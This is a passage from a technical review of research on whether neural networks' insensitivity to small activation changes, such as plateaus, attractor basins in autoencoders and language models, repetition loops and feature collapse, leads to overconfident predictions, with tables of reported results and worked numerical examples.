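| Differences of random pairs | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

All three kinds of candidate feature had exponents above 2, while the controls were very close to 2. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to about 2.0. Contrastive directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models, from Qwen3 1.7B to Yi 1.5 9B.

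The effect is modest. At the median exponent of 2.30, an equal mixture of two contrastive directions needs to be only about 5% larger than a single one. The true effect may be stronger, because a contrastive direction only approximates whatever feature the network uses. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied their method to a tiny artificial network whose features they knew. The exponents were 3 to 3.4 along the true features, and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones.

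They also offer two other explanations for the plateaus. Training may have made the network robust without any special mechanism for removing interference. Or real activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers may return disturbed activations to it. In that case, the network would correct errors without comparing activations with a fixed list of feature directions. The exponents above 2 would still show that the network treats some directions differently from their mixtures.

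Gemma 2 9B, the main model in these experiments, does have plateaus, which makes the Gemma exception harder to interpret. Janiak and colleagues don't say which Gemma model they tried, and they moved activations along a straight line instead of rotating them. A difference in either the model or the method could explain why they did not find the usual pattern.

If the error correction theory is right, plateaus are mostly a useful kind of insensitivity. The network suppresses small, unsystematic disturbances but responds sooner to those that resemble a change in meaning. However, the plateaus also exist along the candidate features, though they are shorter, so a faint but genuine sign of a feature could be lost. It is unknown whether larger models lose more or fewer of these signs. The six models have between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, but each comes from a different family, so the experiments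 can't isolate the effect of size.

### Basins around natural activations

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examine in more detail how the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B treat real and artificial activations. They started with an activation produced by a real text and rotated it in a full circle around the origin, keeping its length constant. They passed every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured how much the vector's length changed and the speed of the output, meaning how far it moved for each small turn of the input.

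For comparison, Finlayson and colleagues made artificial activations with some of the statistics of real ones. The artificial activations hardest to tell apart from real ones came from a normal distribution with the real activations' mean and covariance. In many layers, these artificial vectors became shorter, while real ones became slightly longer. As the artificial vectors passed through more layers, they gradually began to lengthen at the same rate as real ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the network moves artificial activations toward the regions where real ones lie.

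The output moves slowly when the input turns a little away from a real activation, and fastest at around 90 degrees, so a real activation sits in a basin of low speed. Artificial activations looked much the same in a single layer. The two kinds differed when the researchers drew the circle through two activations and sent it through several layers. Between two real activations, the speed rose to a peak, which Finlayson and colleagues call a barrier. Artificial activations mostly shared one basin, with no barrier between them.

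To check how reliable these differences are, they tried to tell real from artificial activations by each measure alone. AUROC here shows how well a measure separates these two kinds of activation, not right answers from wrong ones. These are the values for the artificial activations with matching mean and covariance:

| Model | Change in length, best layer | Height of the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.963 |
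| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.938 |

Both measures separate the two kinds almost perfectly, but the first column reports results from each model's most favourable layer. In layer 31 of Llama, the change in length had an AUROC of 0.555, not much better than chance.

The barriers are evidence against the pessimistic view, although the basins resemble its stable states. Where the speed is high, the layers stretch the space. If they stretch the space between two real activations, they keep the two apart rather than merging them. A network could compress the surroundings of each real activation and still preserve, or even enlarge, the differences between real activations.

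This applies only to the pairs that Finlayson and colleagues tested, which came from random positions in random documents. In some experiments, they also removed all the surrounding text except a marker for its beginning, so attention had almost nothing to bring in from other tokens. They expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts. Such pairs matter most for harmful insensitivity. In the car problem, tests on random pairs can't show whether a barrier separates "toward each other" from "away from each other".

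The word "attracting" also applies only loosely, because an attractor in the strict sense belongs to a map that is applied repeatedly, whereas a language model applies each layer once per token, and every layer is different. An activation can move toward a region over a dozen layers, but the network ends before anyone could tell whether it would stay there. The three models all have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how the basins change with size.

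### Layers that amplify disturbances

In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) found that training makes layers amplify disturbances in two small Pythia models, although one might expect it to make them shrink disturbances if layers correct errors. The models have 6 layers and 70 million parameters, and 12 layers and 160 million parameters. For each layer, Farid looked for the tiny change in the residual stream that the layer stretches most. The layer's exponent is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it stretches this change, minus the natural logarithm of the factor by which the residual stream grows in length. An exponent of 0.75 means that the first factor is e^0.75, or about 2.1, times the second.

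| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of the individual layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole network, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment between layers | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training increased the average stretching per layer from about 2 times to about 10 times in the smaller model, and from 1.8 to nearly 9 times in the larger one. The stretching of the whole network rose much less. (The second row doesn't subtract the growth of the residual stream, so its values aren't directly comparable with those in the first.)

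This is because the layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer stretches a disturbance tenfold if it points north and leaves it unchanged if it points east, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they stretch either disturbance tenfold, whereas two layers that stretched the same direction would stretch a disturbance along it a hundredfold. The last row of the table shows how closely the layers align, with 1 meaning that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. This alignment fell by about half during training in both models.

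Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. This could limit how far a disturbance grows, but the finding concerns what layers add to the stream in ordinary use, so the link to stable regions is a guess.

A network can stretch disturbances strongly in some directions and still have plateaus in most others. In a space with 512 dimensions, a random disturbance typically has only about 4% of its length along any particular direction. If a layer stretches that part tenfold, it is still less than half as long as the original disturbance. An experiment with random disturbances would barely detect this stretching, while Farid's method searches for the direction in which the effect is greatest. Both results fit a network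 that tolerates random noise but reacts strongly to a few kinds of change.

Extremely small disturbances can behave differently from larger ones. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) compared a fairly large disturbance of the input with a microscopic one. The large disturbance grew much more in some directions than in others, broadly as the Jacobian predicted. The microscopic one grew by similar and very large factors in nearly all directions in the later layers. The paper attributes this partly to rounding, since computers store numbers with limited precision, and a disturbance that survives the first rounding can grow from layer to layer. But these factors are relative to the original disturbance. A change of one ten-millionth that grows a thousandfold is still only one ten-thousandth, which would be too small to see on the plots of stable regions. The result contradicts the idea that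 every layer shrinks every disturbance, but not the existence of plateaus.

Farid's measurements cover eight prompts of 16 tokens each, so they are weak evidence about larger models. Even the comparison between the two models depends on whether stretching is measured per layer or from input to output. On the logarithmic scale, the trained 160-million-parameter network stretches disturbances about half as much per layer as the 70-million-parameter one, but it has twice as many layers, so the totals are nearly the same, at about 7.0 and 6.6.

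## Attractors when a network's output is fed back as input

Stable regions resemble attractors, but in mathematics the word has an exact meaning, which requires the same function to act again and again on its own output. Take f(x) = 0.5x + 1. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on toward 2, where it stays because f(2) = 2. Three definitions describe this behaviour:

- A fixed point of f is a point x* with f(x*) = x*.
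- A contraction is a map that brings any two points closer together by at least a constant factor, so that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖ for some c below 1.
- An attractor is a fixed point to which repeated use of f leads from every starting point nearby. Its basin is the set of all starting points that lead to it.

In the example, c is 0.5, so each step halves the distance to 2. A contraction can have only one attractor, because two fixed points would stay the same distance apart. After enough steps, the result is completely insensitive to the starting point.

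A map with several attractors has to contract in some places and stretch in others. For example, f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³ has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. Eight steps take 0.1 to 0.998 and −0.1 to −0.998. The map almost erases the difference between 0.1 and 0.2, but it makes the difference between 0.1 and −0.1 ten times larger. The slope is 0 at −1 and 1, so these points are attractors, and 1.5 at 0, so that point is not. In more dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian replace the slope. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the Jacobian stretches or shrinks a direction that it doesn't turn. A fixed point is an attractor if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, and it cannot be one if any is above 1 in absolute value.

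The basins around natural activations are not attractors in this strict sense, because a language model applies each layer only once per token. The layers can still bring different inputs closer together. Suppose one layer computes 0.5x + 1, which pulls toward 2, and the next computes 0.5x − 3, which pulls toward −6. An input of 10 becomes 6 and then 0, while an input of 2 stays at 2 and then becomes −2. The two values have not settled, but the distance between them has shrunk from 8 to 2. Some newer models reuse the same block of layers many times, and Farid lists as an open problem whether these models settle into cycles.

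### Autoencoders that store their training images

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, so its output can serve as its next input. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, found that when large autoencoders fit a small set of images almost perfectly, the training images become attractors. An autoencoder that copied every image perfectly would have no attractors, because every image would be a fixed point and feeding the output back would never bring two images closer together.

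Radhakrishnan and colleagues' main example was a network with 10 layers of 1,024 units that learned to reconstruct 500 small ImageNet pictures with an error below 10⁻⁸. At all 500 pictures, every eigenvalue of the network's Jacobian was below 1 in absolute value. When they damaged a training picture and ran the network repeatedly on its own output, it often restored the original, but sometimes it produced a similar training picture instead. They also started from 40,000 new pictures and 20,000 samples of random noise, and found no attractors other than the training pictures.

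To study the effect of size, they trained fully connected autoencoders on 100 handwritten digits and counted how many of the digits became attractors:

| Hidden layers | 128 units per layer | 256 units per layer | 512 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 16 | 22 | 38 | 49 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

Both depth and width increased the number of digits stored, but depth did so with fewer parameters. The network with 31 layers of 128 units stored 92 digits, while the one with 6 layers of 512 units stored 12, despite having about three times as many parameters. The largest eigenvalues at the training images also moved closer to zero as the networks grew, so larger networks were more contractive there. Of all the results on size, this is the closest to what the pessimistic view describes.

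However, the effect can be barely visible after a single pass. Another of their autoencoders stored 2,000 digits as attractors, but its output after one pass on a new digit could look like a copy of the input. The output became one of the training digits only after many passes. An eigenvalue of 0.9, for instance, preserves 90% of a difference after one pass but only 0.5% after 50.

Fitting the training images is not enough to make them attractors. For an autoencoder with one hidden layer and one training image, and under simplified starting conditions, Radhakrishnan and colleagues derived the largest eigenvalue:

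λ = v · φ′(v) / φ(v)

Here φ is the activation function, and v is the number each hidden unit receives when the input is the training image. In the example with two sigmoid units, training leads to v = 0.929 and λ = 0.263, so the image is an attractor. But for common smooth activation functions, infinitely many other weights would reproduce the image just as well without making it an attractor. Whether the image becomes an attractor therefore depends on which of these solutions the training algorithm reaches.

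### Width alone does not guarantee attractors

With several training examples, even an extremely wide network may have no attractors. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) studies networks in the limit of infinite width, where training changes each weight so little that one can calculate the trained network directly. Whether a network with one hidden layer has attractors in this limit depends on the length (norm) of the input vectors.

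When the input vectors are short, the hidden units work in the nearly straight middle part of the sigmoid curve. With n training examples, about n − 1 eigenvalues are then equal to 1, and disturbances in those directions don't fade. In simulations with 10 input numbers and 1,000 hidden units, training on 2, 5 and 8 examples gave 1, 4 and 7 eigenvalues near 1, as predicted. Long input vectors push the units into the flat ends of the curve, and the largest eigenvalue falls toward 1/2. Multiplying every image by a constant can therefore determine whether the images become attractors, without changing the network's size.

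Larger capacity can also make attractors less like the training data. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained 30 convolutional autoencoders that compressed each image into a bottleneck of between 2 and 512 numbers. They repeatedly decoded these numbers into an image and encoded the image again. The attractors closely resembled individual training images when the bottleneck had 2 to 16 numbers. The resemblance was weaker in networks with wider bottlenecks, which also reproduced new images better.

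This doesn't contradict the table above, because the networks contract for different reasons. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained large networks on so few images that the networks could fit them almost exactly. A narrow bottleneck forces contraction by limiting the number of directions in which the output can vary. Fumero and colleagues also tracked an autoencoder with a bottleneck of 128 numbers as it trained on handwritten digits. It began with one attractor and gained more during training, whereas the number should have fallen if training made networks settle into a few states.

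These results need not carry over to models that predict text. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so fitting it makes each training example a fixed point. A language model turns text into probabilities for the next token, so its output is a different kind of object from its input. Fumero and colleagues note that their iteration can't be applied directly to classifiers either. The amount of data also matters, because an autoencoder that fits 2,000 pictures almost perfectly is very different from a language model that sees most of its training text once or a few times.

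In another experiment, closer to text prediction, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* to output the frame that follows its input, with the last frame leading back to the first. Starting from random noise, the network reproduced the whole film as a stable cycle, the equivalent of an attractor for a sequence. Storing examples as a cycle also took much smaller networks than storing them individually. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units stored 100 digits as a single cycle, while an autoencoder of that size stored none of them.

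### Repetition loops

Text generation feeds a model's output back as input. The software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text. The text never returns to an earlier state because it keeps growing, but its most recent part can repeat.

Repetition is common in small models when the software always picks the most probable token. Farid let GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts this way for 320 tokens each. In each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. Random sampling makes loops less common. At a temperature of 0.3, about 70% of texts still ended in a loop, but at 0.7 at most 6% did, and at 0.9 none did.

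Farid measures how hard a loop is to leave by its barrier, the smallest gap within one cycle between the logit of the token that continues the loop and the logit of its strongest competitor. If only these two tokens matter, the gap is Δ and the temperature is T, then

probability of leaving at that step = 1/(1 + exp(Δ/T))

The probability of staying in the loop is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)). At T = 1, this is also the formula for the confidence of a two-class classifier with a margin of Δ. The measured strength of the attractor is therefore the same quantity as the model's confidence in the next token, so loops can't be used as evidence that attractors cause high confidence.

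In GPT-2, the median barrier rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At T = 1, if only two tokens were possible, these barriers would correspond to confidences of 59%, 91% and 97%. Farid cites a 2022 finding that explains the rise: a sentence becomes more likely to recur each time it appears in the text. In most loops, the barrier stops rising at some point. Sampling at any temperature above zero would then eventually end the loop, but possibly not before the text reaches its maximum length.

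Farid repeated the analysis on four Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The third column below shows the confidence that corresponds to each barrier at T = 1 with two tokens. The last column shows the temperature at which a text has a 50% chance of staying in its loop for 16 cycles.

| Parameters | Median barrier after levelling off | Corresponding confidence | Median temperature for an even chance |
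|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 3.0 | 95.3% | 0.43 |
| 160 million | 3.6 | 97.3% | 0.48 |
| 410 million | 4.5 | 98.9% | 0.59 |
| 1 billion | 4.8 | 99.2% | 0.64 |

Both the barrier and the temperature needed to leave a loop rise with each increase in model size. This supports the idea that traps get deeper with size, but the evidence comes from a single-author preprint whose largest model has only 1 billion parameters. Farid leaves open whether the trend continues in larger models.

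A network can also be stuck in a deep attractor without being overconfident. A text that has repeated the same sentence twenty times will probably repeat it again, so 97% or 99% confidence in the next token may be reasonable.

A loop doesn't show that the model ignores its input, either. Farid raised the temperature whenever GPT-2 entered a loop. At a starting temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts that ended in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts remained repetitive. Farid attributes the remaining repetition to the text already written, which the higher temperature doesn't change. If that is right, the loop continues because the model responds strongly to the repetition in its input.

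The barrier measures how hard it is for a model to leave a loop, not how often it enters one. Farid also found that the larger Pythia models produced coherent text over a wider range of temperatures, so having loops that were harder to leave did not make them harder to use.

The only post-trained model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B, never fell into an exact loop. Farid gave it 18 grade-school maths problems and up to 1,024 tokens to reason about each. It reached an answer on 5 at a temperature of 0.2, 11 at 0.6 and 4 at 1.0. At 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. A test for exact loops would miss this kind of repetition. The sample is very small, and chance could explain the difference between 5 and 11 (p = 0.09). DeepSeek also recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its much larger reasoning model, R1, to avoid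 endless repetition, so neither size nor post-training removes the problem entirely.

### Paraphrase cycles and diverging texts

Repeatedly asking a model to paraphrase its own output is closer to the mathematical definition of an attractor, because each new text replaces the old one, so the input doesn't keep growing. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which such texts converged to repeating cycles and lost variety. According to Farid's summary of the same study, the cycles appeared even with random sampling and had a period of two, so every second paraphrase was much the same.

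This cycle erases differences in wording, which is mostly harmless if texts with different meanings end up in different cycles. The result would support the pessimistic view only if paraphrasing also led texts with different meanings to the same cycle.

Generation can also magnify differences. Jaca and colleagues added tiny random disturbances to the embeddings of a prompt, about the size of the computer's rounding errors, and compared the resulting texts. They used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and always picked the most probable token. In about 90% of the pairs, both runs began with identical tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged.

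The choice of tokens helps explain this jump. If two candidates have probabilities of 40.01% and 39.99%, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order and change the chosen token, even though the probabilities hardly change. The new token then becomes part of the input for all later tokens. Jaca and colleagues tested the role of attention by limiting how far back the model could attend. With a window of intermediate length, the disturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed, and the texts never diverged.

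This result shows sensitivity to a change that should not matter, so it doesn't show that the model responds well to changes in meaning. It also comes from one model, so it can't show an effect of size. But it rules out the idea that generation always draws similar inputs together. The same system can both fall into loops and separate similar inputs, just as the map with attractors at −1 and 1 sends 0.1 and −0.1 to opposite attractors and keeps them there.

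## Whether insensitivity produces overconfidence

Premise B says that a network that responds weakly to its inputs will be too sure of its answers. An extreme case makes this easy to check. Suppose a network reduces every picture of a cat or a dog to a single number h, which is either +1 or −1, and multiplies h by a weight w to get the gap between the two logits. The network can't respond to any difference between two pictures with the same h, and its confidence is the same for every picture:

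confidence = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ)

The last two columns show confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, when the network gets 90% or 60% of its answers right.

| w | Confidence | Gap at 90% accuracy | Gap at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | −30 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0 | +30 |
| 5 | 99.3% | +9.3 | +39.3 |

All three versions of the network sort the pictures identically, with 90% accuracy, and miss the same differences between them. But one is underconfident, one is calibrated and one is overconfident, so insensitivity doesn't determine the level of confidence. The overconfident version responds more strongly to h than the calibrated one does, since its logit gap changes by 10 rather than 4.4 when h changes sign.

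The last column supports part of premise B. If blurrier pictures reduce the network's accuracy to 60%, its confidence doesn't change. The version with w = 2.2, which was perfectly calibrated, is now 30 points overconfident. A network with separate internal states for sharp and blurred pictures could have lowered its confidence if it had learned in training how blur affects its accuracy.

Training on blurred pictures would not solve the problem for the insensitive network. If half of the training pictures were blurred, the best single confidence would be 75%, which is right on average for that mixture. If the share of blurred pictures then rose to 80%, accuracy would fall to 66%, and the network would be 9 points overconfident. If the share fell to 20%, it would be 9 points underconfident. An insensitive network's confidence does not change with the difficulty of the pictures, so the network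 becomes overconfident only when they get harder.

In Shen's results, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence seems to have barely changed on harder questions, which fits this pattern. But the network may still have distinguished the easy questions from the hard ones, because activations can contain information that stated confidence leaves out.

### Feature collapse

Premise B is most convincing for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs doesn't have to represent how a horse differs from a dog. If a horse gets the same activation as a dog, it also gets the same confidence. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrate this problem, called feature collapse, in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points on a plane, then gave it a grid of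 unrelated points. The network mapped the plane almost onto a line, and mapped one point from far outside both clusters onto a cluster.

The problem is especially serious when the last stage of the network is a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with the distance from the training examples. In a simple case with one training example and no noise, the uncertainty at a distance d, as a share of its maximum, is

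1 − exp(−d²)

At a distance of 3 from the training example, the uncertainty is 99.99% of the maximum. If the earlier layers move the unfamiliar input to within 0.1 of the training example, the uncertainty drops to 1%. The Gaussian process still works as intended, but the earlier layers have made the distance too small.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also show that training can encourage the collapse. The loss for these models includes the logarithm of a determinant calculated from the similarities between training examples. For two examples with similarity k, ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − k². It falls from 1 when k = 0 to 0.02 when k = 0.99, so the network can lower its loss by making the two examples' activations more alike.

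Ordinary classifiers can lose information too, even without this term in their loss. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a classifier may do better on its training data by relying on a few cues and discarding much of the rest of the input.

Compression might make larger models worse at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse to neural collapse, the extreme form of compression. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier observation that representations close to neural collapse make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate from familiar ones. In Wu and Papyan's experiments, larger models showed some properties of neural collapse more strongly. Each of these findings covers only one step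 of the argument.

### Networks that preserve distances

If feature collapse causes overconfidence, preventing it should help. Several methods therefore try to keep the distance between two activations in proportion to the distance between the inputs x and x′:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. The upper limit stops a small change of input from having an enormous effect.

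A common way to impose both limits uses residual connections, so a layer with input x outputs x + g(x). Spectral normalization rescales the weights so that g multiplies any distance by at most some α below 1. The whole layer then multiplies distances by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. Liu and colleagues used this in 2020 in SNGP, which combines such a network with an approximate Gaussian process.

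The guarantee gets weaker with depth. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) gives Liu and colleagues' limits for l layers as (1 − α)^(l−1) and (1 + α)^(l−1). With α = 0.5, the lower limit guarantees that three layers preserve at least a quarter of any distance, but that eleven layers preserve only about a thousandth. A deep network may preserve far more in practice.

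Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested whether the constraint helps a network detect unfamiliar images. They trained two kinds of Gaussian process model on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the models' uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. Both kinds had an AUROC of 0.96 with the constraint, while without it one had 0.88 and the other 0.50, which is no better than chance. But the unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, and the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet, so the architecture could explain some or all of the difference.

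*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) made a closer comparison, using a Wide ResNet with and without spectral normalization. Its method, DDU, keeps the usual softmax output. After training, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of each class and treats an input as unfamiliar if its activation is improbable under all of them. The table's figures are averages over 25 training runs. The last column measures how well each method separated familiar images from those of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

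| Training images | Network | ECE on familiar images | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.85% | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDU | 0.85% | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 4.62% | 0.815 |
| CIFAR-100 | DDU | 4.10% | 0.831 |

DDU recognized unfamiliar images somewhat better than the ordinary network. Part of the gain may come from how it scores images, because the ordinary network used the spread of its output probabilities instead. Calibration on familiar images hardly changed. An ECE of 0.85% leaves little room for improvement, but the results provide no evidence that insensitivity was an important source of calibration error.

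### Whether distance preservation was what helped

Postels and colleagues compared methods of this kind on CIFAR images with 15 types of artificial damage, such as noise and blur. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network and compares the resulting answers. An ensemble averages several separately trained networks. MIR trains a network to retain enough information to reconstruct the image. AUROC again measures how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones.

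| Method | Constrains distances | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | No | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| Dropout | No | 0.866 | 0.818 |
| Ensemble | No | 0.850 | 0.824 |
| SNGP | Yes | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| DDU | Yes | 0.673 | 0.635 |
| MIR | No | 0.790 | 0.726 |

SNGP beat the ordinary network and DDU did much worse, although both use spectral normalization. Postels and colleagues attribute this to how the methods calculate uncertainty. SNGP uses the predicted probabilities, whereas DDU uses only how unusual the activation is. A picture can be hard to classify without being unusual, so DDU may miss many ordinary mistakes. When the task was to label every pixel in simulated driving scenes, DDU's AUROC was 0.467, which is worse than chance, while the ordinary softmax scored 0.854.

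They also varied the strength of each method's constraint, training networks on handwritten digits and testing them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. Stronger constraints clearly tended to improve the uncertainty estimates only for MIR, where the correlation was 0.76. For DUQ, which preserves distances through a penalty on the network's gradients, the correlation was −0.83. If losing distances were the main problem, preserving them more strictly should have helped.

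One likely reason, as Postels and colleagues suggest, is that the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how different the images are. Moving a photograph a few pixels to the side can change most of its pixel values, while a few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. A network that preserves pixel distances responds to both changes, but only the second should affect its answer. These experiments therefore test sensitivity to changes in general, whereas testing premise B requires measuring sensitivity to meaningful changes.

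*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against feature collapse to residual connections. The distance constraint improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs on simple tasks such as handwritten digits, but not significantly on more complex ones. Transformers already have residual connections, so adding the constraint to a language model might achieve little. The paper also found that training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent feature collapse, so it is unclear why a stronger constraint helped MIR.

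Spectral normalization seems to affect distances inside a network. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) found that networks with spectral normalization tended to keep activations farther apart under a deliberate attack, although standard networks did not show the more specific pattern that the paper's theory predicted. Researchers still use such constraints to prevent overconfidence on new data, as in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026).

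### Confidence that grows far from the data

A network can also become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs because its logits remain sensitive to them. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that are linear within each of a finite number of regions, which includes most networks with ReLU activations.

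The argument starts with any input x and multiplies it by an ever larger number α. Because there are only finitely many regions and none of them bends around another, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of each class k is a straight line in α:

zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

The class with the steepest line eventually has the largest logit, and the gap between its logit and the others grows without limit. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α + 0.2, confidence is 67% at α = 1, 99.5% at α = 10 and over 99.99% at α = 20. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because a higher temperature only means the input has to move farther to reach the same confidence.

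The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in the outermost regions. It applies to networks of any size, so it doesn't predict that larger ones are worse.

The most important part of the result for premise B is a comparison with networks that calculate their logits from the distance to each training example. Far from the data, their response to the input fades and their confidence approaches an equal share for every class, which is 10% with ten classes. The network that keeps responding there is the one that becomes overconfident, which is the opposite of what premise B predicts.

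The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have a maximum brightness. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Hein and colleagues typically had to multiply images of random noise by about 8 to reach 99.9% confidence, which usually takes the pixels outside the valid range. The classifier was also overconfident on valid images. Its mean confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on images of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, so it responded to the difference much too weakly.

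Training can change this without changing the network's size. Hein and colleagues added a loss term that rewards low confidence on noise images, including the variations of each image that the network is most confident about. Mean confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, and test error fell from 8.9% to 8.4%. Confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures, which look more like the training data, stayed at 76%.

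### Drift towards a cautious guess

Neural networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output tends to approach the best constant guess, which is the single prediction with the lowest average loss when used for every input. In classification, this guess assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. The pattern appeared on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, with several architectures and three kinds of loss.

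Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's weights. After training, each weight matrix responds mainly to a few directions, the ones that the activations of familiar inputs occupy. The activations of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of their signal. The final output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant guess.

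With two equally common classes, a simplified last layer shows how this fits with the other results. If h is the activation and w the vector of weights that reads it, the logit gap is

‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Let w have length 1:

| Input | Length of h | cos θ | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Unfamiliar, with feature collapse | 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
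| Unfamiliar, mostly outside the directions that w reads | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 65% |
| The same direction, ten times as long | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | 99.8% |

Feature collapse gives an unfamiliar input an activation like that of a familiar one. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the overlap with the weights shrinks while the input stays within a normal range. Hein and colleagues let the input grow until its size outweighs a small overlap.

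Kang and colleagues' theory covers simplified ReLU networks with inputs of limited length, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues. It also suggests an effect of size, because training pushes each weight matrix in deeper and wider networks closer to responding to a single input direction, and the signal from unfamiliar inputs can then be lost more easily. Larger networks would compress their inputs more and respond to them less, as the pessimistic view claims, but they would be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The experiments don't vary size separately, so this remains a prediction.

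The drift has exceptions. Images deliberately altered to mislead a digit classifier produced larger activations than normal ones and moved the output away from the constant guess. Speckled noise had the same effects in a network that estimates age from photographs. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, because its age estimates rose with the noise.

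A network that has drifted all the way to the constant guess can still be poorly calibrated. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the constant guess is "healthy" with 95% confidence. At a hospital where only 60% of scans are healthy, that guess is 35 percentage points overconfident. Whether the constant guess is cautious also depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant guess for the reward of any answer is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, so a network that has lost all information about its input abstains.

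An ordinary classifier's behavior on unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five copies of a small network on the same data. Given the same unfamiliar input, some copies were nearly certain while others were very unsure. The copies were all the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

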